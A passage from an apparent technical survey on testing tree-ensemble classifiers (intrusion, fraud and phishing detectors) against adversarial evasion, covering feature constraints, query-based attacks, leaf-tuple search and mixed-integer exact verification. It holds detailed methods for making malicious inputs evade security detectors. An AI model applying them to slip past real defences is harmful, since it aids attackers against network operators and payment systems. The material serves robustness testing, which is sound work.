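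Not rounding at all is worse. If the training data contain counts of 10 and 11, the forest may have a split threshold at 10.5 packets, or 0.21 on the scaled feature. An attack with ε = 0.015 can raise a count of 10 to 10.75 and cross that threshold, although the budget is too small to reach 11. The tester then records an evasion with an input that cannot exist. Rounding each changed value back towards the original avoids both problems. On this feature, it allows no change at ε = 0.015, a change of up to two packets at ε = 0.05 and up to five at ε = 0.1.

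Li measured the effect of rounding on NSL-KDD, an old intrusion-detection benchmark, where the attack could change 17 whole-number features. Rounding made no measurable difference at ε = 0.01, but it lowered the attack success rate by 3.6% at ε = 0.05 and by 22% to 26% at ε = 0.15 and above. The effect may be greater at large budgets because they put yes/no features at values such as 0.3, which rounding returns to 0. Li tested language models that read the values as text, so the size of the effect may not carry over to forests.

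### Categories and unequal costs

Categorical features are usually one-hot encoded, with one column per category, set to 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. Suppose a fraud detector has three such columns for the device that sent a payment, an Android phone is (1, 0, 0), and the forest splits each column at 0.5. FGSM at ε = 0.3 might return (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which has no effect on the forest because no value crosses the threshold. At ε = 0.6 it might return (0.4, 0.6, 0.6), which the forest treats as two other devices at once. A correct attack replaces one category with another in a single step. This change has size 1 under the L∞ norm, so the attacker can't change the device at all if ε is below 1 and can switch to any device otherwise.

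Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that distance is the wrong limit for such data. Researchers on images bound the distance so that a person won't notice the change. It is unclear what "unnoticeable" would mean for a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone, and a fraudster may not care. What limits the fraudster is the expense, so Kireev and colleagues replace the distance with a cost that adds up over the features:

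c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x′₁) + … + c_d(x_d, x′_d)

Each feature has its own cost function, which can assign a higher cost to an increase than to a decrease, or a fixed cost to a change of category. The costs are added together, so changing ten features has a higher total cost than changing one, unlike under the L∞ norm.

The budget can also depend on how much the attacker would gain. In the utility version, an attack is worth making only if the gain minus the cost is at least a margin τ. Suppose that τ is zero, a new email address costs $1 and a different device costs $150. A fraudster who would gain $100 can afford only the new address, while one who would gain $2,000 can afford both. A single ε for all transactions would allow the first fraudster too much change or the second too little.

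Their attack needs only the model's scores, so it runs on boosted trees. It tries every permitted single-feature change, divides each gain in score by the cost of the change, makes the change with the highest ratio, and repeats from the new input. Continuous features can take only values on a grid, so the attack may miss a cheaper evasion between grid points. Keeping the 10 or 100 best candidates at each step instead of one didn't improve the success rate on card payments, and results on Twitter bot accounts were equivalent. In both cases the attacker could change only a few features, so a greedy search might do worse when the attacker can change more.

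Defenders rarely know how much each change costs the attacker. Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound on these costs is enough, since a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs.

### Inputs that no real event could produce

Even if an attack changes only the allowed features by allowed amounts, the numbers in the altered row may be inconsistent with each other. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2020) distinguishes feature-space attacks, which change the numbers given to the model, from problem-space attacks, which change the real object those numbers are computed from. For an intrusion detector, that object is a sequence of packets, so a feature-space attack matters in practice only if some sequence of packets produces the altered numbers.

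Debicha and colleagues list actions an attacker can take in problem space, such as delaying packets, adding packets and padding their contents. One action changes several features. Suppose a device sends ten packets of 500 bytes, one per second. The flow lasts 9 seconds and carries 5,000 bytes, or 556 bytes per second. Stretching the interval between packets to 1.1 seconds raises the duration to 9.9 seconds and lowers the rate to 505 bytes per second. FGSM changes each feature separately, so it might raise the duration to 9.9 seconds and the rate to 611 bytes per second while leaving the total at 5,000 bytes, a combination that no sequence of packets can produce.

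Vitorino and colleagues require an altered flow to be valid, meaning it could occur on a network, and coherent, meaning it still achieves the attack's purpose. Validity rules out a minimum gap between packets that exceeds the maximum gap. A flood with longer gaps between packets may be valid, but if it is too slow to overload the server, classifying it as benign is correct. They therefore forbid a minimum gap longer than any recorded for that class of attack.

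Kireev and colleagues impose no such requirement. They count any feasible input within the attacker's budget that achieves the attacker's goal as a threat, whether or not its true class has changed. The two positions are still similar. A flood that no longer harms the server brings the attacker no gain, so a utility limit would also exclude it, provided the gain is calculated for the altered input. They mostly assume that the gain stays constant, which suits a fixed payment better than a flood.

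Holding constant the features that an attacker can't set directly does not ensure that the altered rows are consistent. Li reports a violation rate of 0% but explains that this is true by construction, since the check covers only whether those features changed. Holding them constant can even create inconsistencies. On UNSW-NB15, Li's attack could change the bytes sent but not the sending rate, so changing the bytes makes the two inconsistent unless the duration changes in exact proportion.

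Zaro measured how common such contradictions are. The attack code already clipped values to the training range, rounded whole-number features and put each minimum, mean and maximum back in order. Zaro then checked eight identities among the derived features, including bytes per second = total bytes / duration. All clean test flows satisfied them. On average across the identities, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke an identity that involved a changed feature, depending on the attack and budget. Even at ε = 0.05, the share was 74% to 81%, so small budgets do not avoid the problem.

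Zaro repeated most of the attacks with a repair step that recomputed the derived features after every change. Under a score-based search at ε = 0.5, repair changed the forest's detection rate from 99.8% to 99.7% and XGBoost's from 99.3% to 99.4%. Few attacks evaded either model even without repair, so these results are weak evidence of how repair affects attacks on trees. The convolutional network provides better evidence. The same search reduced its detection rate to 18.7% without repair and 20.7% with it, so nearly as many evasions succeeded when the features had to be consistent. At budgets up to 0.2, though, repair raised the network's lowest detection rate from 90.9% to 94.3%, cutting missed flows by more than a third. The transformer's lowest rate fell slightly, from 94.6% to 93.2%. Zaro concludes that repair doesn't systematically weaken the attacks, and cautions that satisfying eight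 identities doesn't guarantee that a matching packet sequence exists.

Repair can push a derived feature past its own limit even when the attacker stays within the limits on the features that determine it. For example, if an attacker multiplies the bytes by 1.9 and divides the duration by 1.9, the rate rises by a factor of about 3.6. The simplest rule is to apply the budget only to features that the attacker sets directly and to calculate the derived ones from them without a separate limit.

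### Attacks with the constraints built in

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, use two attacks that enforce such relations during the search. Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD) turns each relation into a penalty that is zero when the relation holds and grows as the violation grows. For "the minimum must not exceed the maximum", the penalty could be max(0, minimum − maximum). CAPGD then takes PGD steps to maximise

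loss − sum of penalties

After every step, the attack moves the input back to one that satisfies the relations, and it adjusts the step size as it goes. It needs the gradient of the model's loss, so it cannot run on forests or XGBoost.

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and then a slower evolutionary search called MOEVA. MOEVA keeps a population of altered inputs and produces new ones from the best. It ranks them by the model's probability for the correct class, the size of the change and the total penalty, with lower values being better for all three. MOEVA needs only the model's scores, so it can still run on a tree ensemble.

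Djilani and colleagues applied CAA with ε = 0.5 to tree ensembles from TabularBench, a benchmark for attacks on tabular classifiers. The LCLD dataset covers credit applications, URL covers legitimate and phishing web addresses, and WIDS covers intensive-care patients. The table gives recall, the percentage of positive cases the model labelled correctly. The last column is calculated from the other two.

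| Data and model | Before attack | Under CAA | Share of correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 57% |
| LCLD, XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 85% |
| URL, random forest | 95.9 | 48.3 | 50% |
| URL, XGBoost | 97.4 | 16.3 | 83% |
| WIDS, random forest | 49.3 | 11.0 | 78% |
| WIDS, XGBoost | 80.4 | 35.7 | 56% |

Tree ensembles can evidently fail badly even when every altered input has to satisfy the relations. The figures may still overstate the forests' robustness. On LCLD, inputs computed on a neural network called VIME and then transferred reduced the forest's recall to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% under the direct search, and reduced XGBoost's to 10.2%. The forest had appeared more robust than XGBoost on that data set because the direct search missed evading inputs. A longer search might also have found more of them. On URL, raising MOEVA's iterations from 50 to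 200 more than halved the recall of two pre-trained transformer models, and the tree ensembles were tested with 100.

The test should also match the attacker's stated goal. Djilani and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a positive label, but they attack cases that are already positive. In their loan example, a positive label means approval. If LCLD uses the same coding, the test measured how easily an approval can be turned into a rejection, which no applicant would want.

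### Too few constraints or too many

Leaving out a real constraint can make a forest look weaker than it is. Suppose that x1 and x2 in the example forest are the shares of packets sent and received, which must add up to 1. The input (0.60, 0.40) satisfies this constraint. FGSM with ε = 0.15 evades the forest at (0.45, 0.25), as before, but these shares add up to only 0.70. Evasion requires x1 to be at most 0.50 and x2 to be at most 0.30, so the shares of an evading input can add up to at most 0.80. A real attacker starting from (0.60, 0.40) could therefore never evade the forest.

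Adding a false constraint instead makes the forest look more robust than it is. If the shares are independent but the tester fixes x2 at 0.40, even an exact search would report that the input is safe at every budget, because no change to x1 alone evades the forest. The input's actual minimal evasion distance is 0.10.

With an exact search, removing constraints can lower robust accuracy but never raise it, because the attacker keeps every option and gains new ones. A forest that is provably robust when all features can move is therefore robust against every more restricted attacker with the same budget. This doesn't hold for attacks that may miss evading inputs. An unconstrained attack may try impossible inputs that the forest happens to classify correctly and miss a possible input nearby that would have evaded it. Vitorino and colleagues warn that models can seem robust for this reason. If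 an attack ignores the relations between features and repairs only its final input, the repaired input may no longer evade the forest, so the repair should happen during the search.

Their own constrained attack lowered XGBoost's accuracy on malicious flows from over 99% to 68.35% on IoT-23, and LightGBM, another boosting library, fell to 26.04% on Bot-IoT. Zaro's forest missed almost no malicious flows at ε = 0.2. The two studies used different data and models, but they also permitted different changes. Vitorino and colleagues limited the changes to values and combinations recorded for the same class of attack, and their patterns covered the protocol, the destination port and the connection flags. Zaro's attacker could not change the flags or the victim's replies, and Zaro suspects, but has not tested, that many of the trees' splits use those features.

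A tester can check such a suspicion by allowing changes to the fixed features, one group at a time, and repeating the attack. If detection falls sharply once the attack can change the TCP flags, the forest's robustness depends on real attackers being unable to change them. A network engineer can judge whether they could.

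## Attacks that only query the model

A query attack submits altered inputs to the forest and uses the outputs to decide what to try next. It needs neither a gradient nor a substitute model. The forest's flat regions still make the search harder, because many changes leave the output unchanged and so give no information about which direction to search.

A score-based attack can measure progress before the label changes, for example when one more tree out of 200 changes its vote. A decision-based attack gets only the label, so it usually starts from an input that already evades the forest and moves that input closer to the original. Someone testing their own forest can run both kinds.

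### One feature at a time

The simplest score-based attack is SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. On a table it works like this:

1. Pick a feature at random that the attack has not yet tried.
2. Add ε to it and query the model. If the probability of the true class falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise subtract ε instead, and keep that change if the probability falls.
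4. If neither change helps, leave the feature alone.
5. Repeat until the label changes or no features remain.

The main setting is the step size ε. Each feature moves at most once, so the result stays within L∞ distance ε of the original input. The attack ends after at most two queries per feature, or 80 for a table with 40 columns, so a larger query budget can't make it stronger. Images have far more values to try, and on ImageNet SimBA made a median of 944 queries.

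Guo and colleagues assume that the model returns continuous scores. On a ResNet-50 image classifier, 73% of randomly chosen single-pixel changes lowered the true class's probability when either added or subtracted, and larger steps usually lowered it further. A forest's score may not change at all, or it may fall and then rise again as the step grows.

Both problems show up in the example forest. From (0.60, 0.40) with ε = 0.15, SimBA lowers x1 to 0.45 and x2 to 0.25. Each change removes one vote for "attack", and the forest outputs "benign". With ε = 0.25, SimBA tries 0.85 and 0.35 for x1, then 0.65 and 0.15 for x2. All four inputs still get three votes for "attack", so SimBA stops where it started. This happens because it tests only the ends of each interval, and the strips where trees vote "benign" lie between them.

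Like finite differences, SimBA misses leaves that require several features to change together. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction on boosted trees, using a search that starts from an evading input and moves it closer to the original. On handwritten digits, the average Euclidean distance from the original was 0.229 when the search could change only one feature per move, and 0.081 when each move could go to any other leaf of a tree. On HIGGS, a physics data set, the gap was much smaller (0.011 against 0.008).

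SimBA never revisits a feature, so an early change that gains one vote can block a later one that would have gained ten. Rerunning it with a different feature order and several smaller step sizes takes little compute and partly makes up for this.

### Random search at the corners and inside the box

Square Attack can revisit features and change many at once. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for images. It first moves every value to one end of its permitted interval, x − ε or x + ε. At each query it then picks a square of pixels, moves each colour channel in that square to a randomly chosen end, and computes

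loss = score of the true class − highest score of any other class

It keeps the change only if the loss falls, and stops once the model misclassifies the input.

The tester sets the number of queries and the share p of values that the first proposals change. With p = 0.5 and forty columns, the first proposals change about twenty columns at once. In a run of 10,000 queries, p halves after 10, 50 and 200 queries and five more times after that. Columns in a table have no natural neighbours, so the code has to group them in some other way.

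Changing several columns at once helps with trees whose vote changes only when x1 and x2 both fall, the kind on which finite differences fail. Square Attack rejects a proposal that lowers only one of them, because the loss stays the same, but accepts one that lowers both. Late in the run, each proposal changes a single column, so the attack can no longer change that vote. A simple modification, accepting proposals that leave the loss unchanged, lets it lower x1 first and x2 later.

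Square Attack has a more basic limitation in that it tries only corners, where each feature changes by plus or minus ε. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this because successful L∞ attacks on images usually end at corners. No corner evades the example forest at ε = 0.25, so Square Attack would fail on (0.60, 0.40) even with unlimited queries. At ε = 0.15 one corner evades the forest, and the attack has a one in four chance of starting there.

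A uniform random draw from the box can land in the interior. At ε = 0.25 the box is 0.50 wide in each feature and each "benign" strip is 0.10 wide, so a draw evades the forest with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. This baseline beats both SimBA and Square Attack here, but it gets much worse when more features have to land in their strips at the same time. If each strip fills a fifth of its interval, the chances are:

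| Features that must change together | Chance per draw | Draws for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14 |
| 2 | 4% | 74 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 373 |
| 5 | 0.032% | about 9,400 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | about 29 million |

Scores can make the search much easier. Suppose ten features each control one vote and the attacker needs all ten votes. A search could redraw one random feature at a time, anywhere in its interval, and keep the new value if a vote changes in the attacker's favour. It would need about 146 queries on average, compared with nearly ten million if it redrew all ten features independently for each query. This only works if each feature affects the score on its own.

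Random draws can also serve as a control, like the random signs used to check transferred FGSM. A query attack that can't beat the same number of random draws is either badly configured or unsuited to the model. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) attacked XGBoost and two pre-trained table models through a substitute, and the attack beat uniform noise under the same L∞ budget in most settings.

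### When only the label is visible

The Boundary Attack was the first well-known decision-based method. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes how it starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and proposes random moves that bring it closer to the original. It keeps a move only if the model still gives a wrong label. The original version uses only Euclidean distance and needs many queries, partly because it makes no use of the moves it discards.

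HopSkipJump, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, uses the failed moves too. Each round has three steps:

1. Search by repeated halving between the current evading input and the original, and stop just on the evading side of the boundary.
2. Query the model at B random points close to that input and estimate which way leads deeper into the evading region.
3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the result evades the model.

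The estimate in step 2 is

direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δ·u_b) · u_b

where u_b is a random direction of length 1, δ the probe size, and φ is +1 if the probe evades the model and −1 if it doesn't. To reduce noise, the attack also subtracts the average of φ over the probes. Chen and colleagues start with 100 probes and increase the number with the square root of the round. They set δ to the current distance divided by the number of features. There is one version for Euclidean distance and one for L∞, and the tester should choose the one that matches the budget.

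The L∞ version does well on the example forest. Suppose the test data contain a benign flow at (0.42, 0.29), which differs from (0.60, 0.40) by at most 0.18 in either feature. The boundary search moves both features to within r of their original values. At r = 0.09 the result is (0.51, 0.31), which fails, but r = 0.135, 0.1125 and 0.10125 all succeed. These four queries reduce the distance to 0.10125, close to the true minimum of 0.10, before the attack has estimated any direction.

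The starting point made this easy. For an untargeted attack, Chen and colleagues mix the original with uniform random noise and raise the share of noise until the label changes. From (0.60, 0.40), this changes the label for only about one noise point in ten, because the others lie in directions that miss the evading region.

The direction estimate is less reliable on a forest than on a smooth model. The convergence proof assumes a smooth score with a non-zero slope at the boundary, but a forest's boundary consists of flat faces that meet at right angles. Close to one face, the probes detect only the threshold that forms it, so the estimated direction points along a single feature. Zhang and colleagues show a three-tree example in which an attack moving along the boundary gets stuck, because it would have to move farther from the original before it could reach a closer evading region.

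Cheng, Le and colleagues took another approach. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018), they search over directions instead of inputs. For a direction θ from the original input x, they define

g(θ) = the smallest distance λ > 0 at which x + λ·θ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label

The OPT attack searches for the direction with the smallest g. To evaluate g for the first direction, it moves outward in small steps until the label changes, then locates the crossing by binary search. It estimates the gradient of g by averaging over 20 small random changes to the direction, with a smoothing parameter of 0.005. Sign-OPT, a later version, checks only whether each change brings the boundary closer, which takes one query per change.

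Cheng and colleagues say that g is usually continuous even when the classifier isn't, and show this for a small boosted model, but g isn't continuous for the example forest. On the diagonal running down and left from (0.60, 0.40), the label changes at a Euclidean distance of 0.14. As the direction turns away from the diagonal, g rises to 0.22, and then the ray misses the evading region. For about nine directions in ten, g has no finite value, so the attack has no slope to follow. Starting in the direction of a real input of another class, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, guarantees a finite value.

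They also published some of the earliest attack results on boosted trees, using LightGBM models for HIGGS and for handwritten digits:

| Data | Queries per input | Average Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 4,229 | 0.346 |
| HIGGS | 11,139 | 0.218 |
| HIGGS | 29,598 | 0.170 |
| Digits | 5,125 | 0.611 |
| Digits | 11,858 | 0.558 |
| Digits | 32,230 | 0.551 |

On the digits, after about 52,000 queries, the same attack fooled a neural network at an average distance of 1.05, nearly twice the distance for the boosted trees. The trees' distances are upper bounds, so the trees were at least this easy to evade. On HIGGS, the last increase in queries still shortened the distance by 22%, so the attack had not finished. On the digits, it shortened the distance by only 1%, but the attack could have levelled off at a poor local minimum.

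These attacks can greatly overestimate the smallest change needed to evade a model. Zhang and colleagues attacked a boosted digit classifier with 200 trees per class and divided each attack's average L∞ distance by the true minimum, which they found by exact search. The ratio was 13.9 for Sign-OPT and 8.4 for HopSkipJump. Cube, a random search along the edge of the L∞ box designed for tree ensembles, came within a factor of 4. If an input's true minimum evasion distance is 0.01, an 8.4-fold overestimate like HopSkipJump's would give 0.084, and a test at ε = 0.05 would wrongly count the input as robust.

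### Three attacks on four security data sets

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* gives the most direct comparison of query attacks on tree ensembles. Rajhans and Khawarey ran ZOO, HopSkipJump and Square Attack on random forests and XGBoost models for phishing detection and three kinds of network traffic. The table gives clean accuracy and the robustness index, which is the average accuracy over perturbation budgets up to 0.30 standard deviations. Stronger attacks produce a lower index.

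| Data (features) | Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48) | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing (48) | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
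| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

Square Attack gave the lowest index in all eight rows. The choice of attack also changed which model looked more robust. On the phishing data, XGBoost did better than the forest under ZOO and far worse under Square Attack. On UNSW-NB15, the forest did slightly better than XGBoost under HopSkipJump and worse under Square Attack. The forest's index on UNSW-NB15 was 0.844 under HopSkipJump and 0.184 under Square Attack, so testing it with HopSkipJump alone would have overstated its robustness.

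ZOO, which estimates slopes by finite differences, did not fail for lack of queries. It used 20 queries per feature plus 20 more, or 980 per budget on the phishing data, compared with 150 for Square Attack. When Rajhans and Khawarey varied ZOO's settings against XGBoost on the phishing data, the index stayed at 0.970 whether ZOO measured 12% or 100% of the features, and at 0.920 whether it took 20 steps or 200. The same increases helped slightly against the forest, lowering the index from 0.957 to 0.926 and from 0.843 to 0.820. On UNSW-NB15, measuring more features lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above Square Attack's 0.299.

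The paper's explanation for the difference between the models is that averaging gives the forest a smoother boundary. But a forest's score, like XGBoost's, is constant between thresholds. A simpler explanation is that the forests had more thresholds to cross. On the phishing and UNSW-NB15 datasets, their trees could have up to 12 levels and 4,095 splits each, compared with 6 levels and 63 splits for XGBoost's.

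HopSkipJump is probably a stronger attack than these results indicate. It ran for eight rounds with 20 probes each, whereas its designers start with 100. Even on a perfectly flat boundary in 43 dimensions, 20 random probes give a direction whose cosine with the correct one is only about 0.5, compared with about 0.8 for 100 probes. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that HopSkipJump falls behind as the number of features grows, but its gap to Square Attack on the forests shows no clear trend. The gap was 0.035 with 10 features, 0.660 with 43, 0.012 with 48 and 0.127 with 83.

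The sample sizes and budgets limit the comparison further. ZOO and Square Attack ran on 300 test inputs and HopSkipJump on 120, where an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The difference of 0.012 on the phishing forest therefore means little. The table comes from single runs. Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the experiments with five random seeds, but the only robustness result they report from those runs is the gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost, which averaged between 0.534 and 0.575, depending on the data set, with standard deviations of at most 0.035. The forest's ZOO result on UNSW-NB15 is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 0.806 in one place and 0.949 in another. A baseline of 0.809 in a separate experiment supports the lower figure.

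None of the attacks enforced limits on the features, which matters most for the phishing result. The paper describes the phishing features as binary or ternary, although some, such as those based on URL length, apparently take many values. A yes/no feature coded as 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so ε = 0.30 moves it by at most 0.15, for example from 1 to 0.85, which is not a value any real web page has.

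This could explain part of XGBoost's collapse. Its histogram-based training can place a threshold exactly on an observed value, so that inputs of 1 and 0.99 take different branches. Square Attack would cross that threshold with a small decrease. ZOO as implemented here would miss the threshold because it measures only the effect of increases. Scikit-learn's thresholds lie halfway between observed values, so changes within this budget can't reach them. This explanation is untested, but a tester could check it by rounding the altered inputs to permitted values and classifying them again.

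On NF-ToN-IoT, where half the test flows were benign, accuracy under Square Attack ended near 50%. The attack may have made the models misclassify nearly all flows of one class and few of the other. An operator would need the accuracy on malicious flows alone.

### Checking that the attack has converged

For a tester, the number of queries is a setting to increase until the result stops changing, for example by doubling it repeatedly and recording the success rate, or the median distance for a decision-based attack, each time. Early figures can be far off, even on smooth models. Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump's median L∞ distance against a neural network on small colour images was 0.023 after 1,000 queries, 0.008 after 5,000 and 0.005 after 20,000.

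A flat curve shows only that this attack will not improve further. ZOO's curve on the phishing data was flat at a robustness index close to clean accuracy, and Square Attack's curve on the example input at ε = 0.25 would be flat at zero success. Before accepting a plateau, the tester should also run the attack at smaller budgets and add a search that draws values from inside the box.

Restarts help when the outcome depends on where the attack begins. If each noise start has a one in ten chance of finding the evading region, ten starts find it 65% of the time and thirty find it 96%. For decision-based attacks, real inputs that the forest assigns to the other class are better starting points than noise, because they are already on the evading side. Chen and colleagues warn that an arbitrary start of this kind can trap the attack in a bad local minimum, so the tester should use several, including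 the closest ones, and keep the smallest distance found.

A benign flow used as a starting point may have a different protocol from the malicious flow under test, and the attacker may not be able to change it. The tester should copy the values of any features the attacker can't change from the malicious flow into the starting point, then check that the forest still labels it "benign". Starting points that fail this check are unusable. If all of them fail, the tester first has to search for an evading input by varying only the features the attacker can change.

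For an outside attacker, queries cost money and may attract attention. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures robustness by the number of queries an attacker needs to evade the model. This is reasonable for a detector behind a rate limit, but the number depends on the attack. The paper assumes that the attacker searches along weighted feature directions with repeated halving, and a more efficient attack could need far fewer queries on the same model.

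## Attacks that read the trees, and exact search

A tester using a query attack has to find by trial where a forest's output changes. The model file shows these places because it contains every split threshold and leaf value. With the file, a tester can skip inputs that make no difference and, with enough computing time, can prove that no evading input exists within the budget.

For a single tree, the proof takes one pass over the leaves. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compute the box of inputs that reaches each leaf and measure how far the original input is from that box in each feature, with a gap of zero if the feature's value is already within the box. The largest of these gaps is the L∞ distance to the leaf, and the tree's minimal evasion distance is the smallest distance to any leaf with a different label. From (0.60, 0.40), the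 nearest "benign" leaf is 0.10 away in tree 1 of the example forest, 0.10 away in tree 2 and 0.60 away in tree 3. The running time is proportional to the number of nodes, so the method works even for very large trees.

An ensemble is much harder to attack than a single tree, because the nearest "benign" leaves of different trees may lie in different directions, so that no single input reaches them all. Checking every combination of leaves is infeasible, since a hundred trees with 16 leaves each have about 10¹²⁰ combinations, although most of these include leaves with contradictory conditions and so match no input.

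### Trying every threshold

One practical attack changes a single feature at a time and uses the trees' thresholds to choose which values to try. It needs to try only one value in each gap between neighbouring thresholds that the budget allows it to reach.

On the example forest at ε = 0.25, x1 can range from 0.35 to 0.85, which includes the thresholds 0.40 and 0.50. The search tries x1 = 0.40, where all three trees still vote "attack", and x1 = 0.50, where tree 1 votes "benign". It keeps the second value, finds x2 = 0.30 in the same way, and evades the forest at (0.50, 0.30). SimBA and Square Attack both fail at this budget. If the search always picks the value closest to the original within each gap between thresholds, it also finds the smallest change that evades this forest, 0.10.

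Running the whole model once per threshold is slow for an ensemble with thousands of trees. Kantchelian and colleagues instead walk down each tree once, following every branch the input could take if at most one feature changed. At each leaf they record which feature had to change, the range of values that leads there and the effect on the tree's output. Adding up these records over all trees gives the model's score for every change to any one feature. Their attack makes the best change and repeats until the label flips. It keeps the number of changed features low but doesn't limit the size of the changes. A tester can add that limit by restricting the ranges to the budget.

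All such searches can stall at the starting point. Suppose trees 1 and 2 are changed so that each votes "benign" only if 0.40 < x1 ≤ 0.50 and 0.20 < x2 ≤ 0.30. The input (0.50, 0.30) still evades the forest, so the minimal evasion distance is still 0.10. But if the search starts from (0.60, 0.40) and lowers only x1 to 0.50, x2 is still outside its range and all three trees still vote "attack". No change to a single feature alters the score unless x1 falls to 0, so the search stalls.

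Trying pairs of features would work against this forest, but the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of features changed at once. With 42 changeable features and 24 thresholds within reach on each, there are about 1,000 candidates for single features, half a million for pairs and 160 million for triples.

### Moving from leaf to leaf

The leaf-tuple attack of Zhang and colleagues starts from an input that already evades the ensemble and moves it towards the original. A leaf tuple is the list of leaves that an input reaches, one per tree. The attack works as follows:

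1. Find an evading input at random and bring it closer to the original by repeated halving.
2. Look up its leaf tuple and move to the point in the tuple's box that is nearest to the original.
3. List the tuples that differ from this one in a single tree's leaf and that some input can reach. Among those that still evade the ensemble, choose the one whose box comes nearest to the original.
4. Repeat until no such tuple is nearer than the current one.

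A leaf can limit several features, so changing one leaf can move several features at once, which searches that change one feature per step can't do. The attack saves time by considering only the trees whose leaf boxes end exactly where the current input lies. On a boosted digit classifier with 400 relevant trees, it examined about 368 tuples per step and stopped after about 159 steps. Each step took roughly as much computation as one prediction by the whole ensemble.

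On the changed example forest, every evading input with x1 above 0 lies in the same small box. Step 2 therefore returns (0.50, 0.30) immediately, and the hard part is finding a starting point. The box covers 1% of the unit square, so on average one uniform random draw in 100 lands in it. As with decision-based attacks, starting from real inputs that the forest labels "benign" is a useful alternative.

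Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with an exact search on boosted trees and on random forests of up to 8 levels. The table shows the average L∞ distance, with features scaled to between 0 and 1, and the average time per input. Covertype is a forestry data set.

| Data and model | Leaf-tuple distance | True minimum | Leaf-tuple time | Exact search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, boosted trees | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.24 s | 375 s |
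| Digits, random forest | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.06 s | 21 s |
| Covertype, boosted trees | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.04 s | 10 min |
| Covertype, random forest | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.04 s | 72 s |
| HIGGS, boosted trees | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.04 s | 52 min |
| HIGGS, random forest | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.01 s | 21 s |

On the nine random forests in the study, the attack's average distance was at most 17% above the true minimum. The 17% figure is approximate because it comes from rounded values for HIGGS. On boosted trees, the average distance was sometimes about twice the minimum.

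The leaf-tuple attack is faster but somewhat less accurate than the search that could move to any leaf of a tree. On the boosted digit classifier, the leaf-tuple attack without its optional random jumps reached an average Euclidean distance of 0.108 in 0.11 seconds, while the slower search reached 0.081 in 2.37 seconds.

### Evasion as a mixed-integer program

An exact search has to consider all features and all trees together. Kantchelian and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear expression under linear constraints and restricts some variables to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi can then solve it.

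For the original example forest and the input (0.60, 0.40), the program has one variable per threshold. It is 1 if the altered input is at or below the threshold and 0 if it is above:

| Variable | Equals 1 if |
|---|---|
| p₁ | x1 ≤ 0 |
| p₂ | x1 ≤ 0.40 |
| p₃ | x1 ≤ 0.50 |
| p₄ | x2 ≤ 0.20 |
| p₅ | x2 ≤ 0.30 |

A value at or below 0.40 is also at or below 0.50, so the variables have to satisfy

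p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ and p₄ ≤ p₅

The program also has one variable per leaf, which is 1 for the leaf that the input reaches and 0 for the tree's other leaves:

| Tree | "Attack" leaves | "Benign" leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | l₁ (x1 up to 0.40), l₃ (x1 above 0.50) | l₂ (x1 between them) |
| 2 | l₄ (x2 up to 0.20), l₆ (x2 above 0.30) | l₅ (x2 between them) |
| 3 | l₈ (x1 above 0) | l₇ (x1 up to 0) |

If tree 1 tests 0.50 before 0.40 and tree 2 tests 0.30 before 0.20, these constraints connect the leaves to the thresholds:

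- Tree 1: l₁ + l₂ + l₃ = 1, l₁ + l₂ = p₃, l₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₂
- Tree 2: l₄ + l₅ + l₆ = 1, l₄ + l₅ = p₅, l₄ ≤ p₄ ≤ 1 − l₅
- Tree 3: l₇ + l₈ = 1, l₇ = p₁

At x1 = 0.45, for example, p₃ is 1 and p₂ is 0. The second constraint for tree 1 then allows only its first two leaves, and the third constraint rules out the first leaf, so l₂ = 1 and the tree votes "benign".

The altered input has to collect at least two "benign" votes:

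l₂ + l₅ + l₇ ≥ 2

Finally, the program minimises a variable b that is at least as large as the change to each feature:

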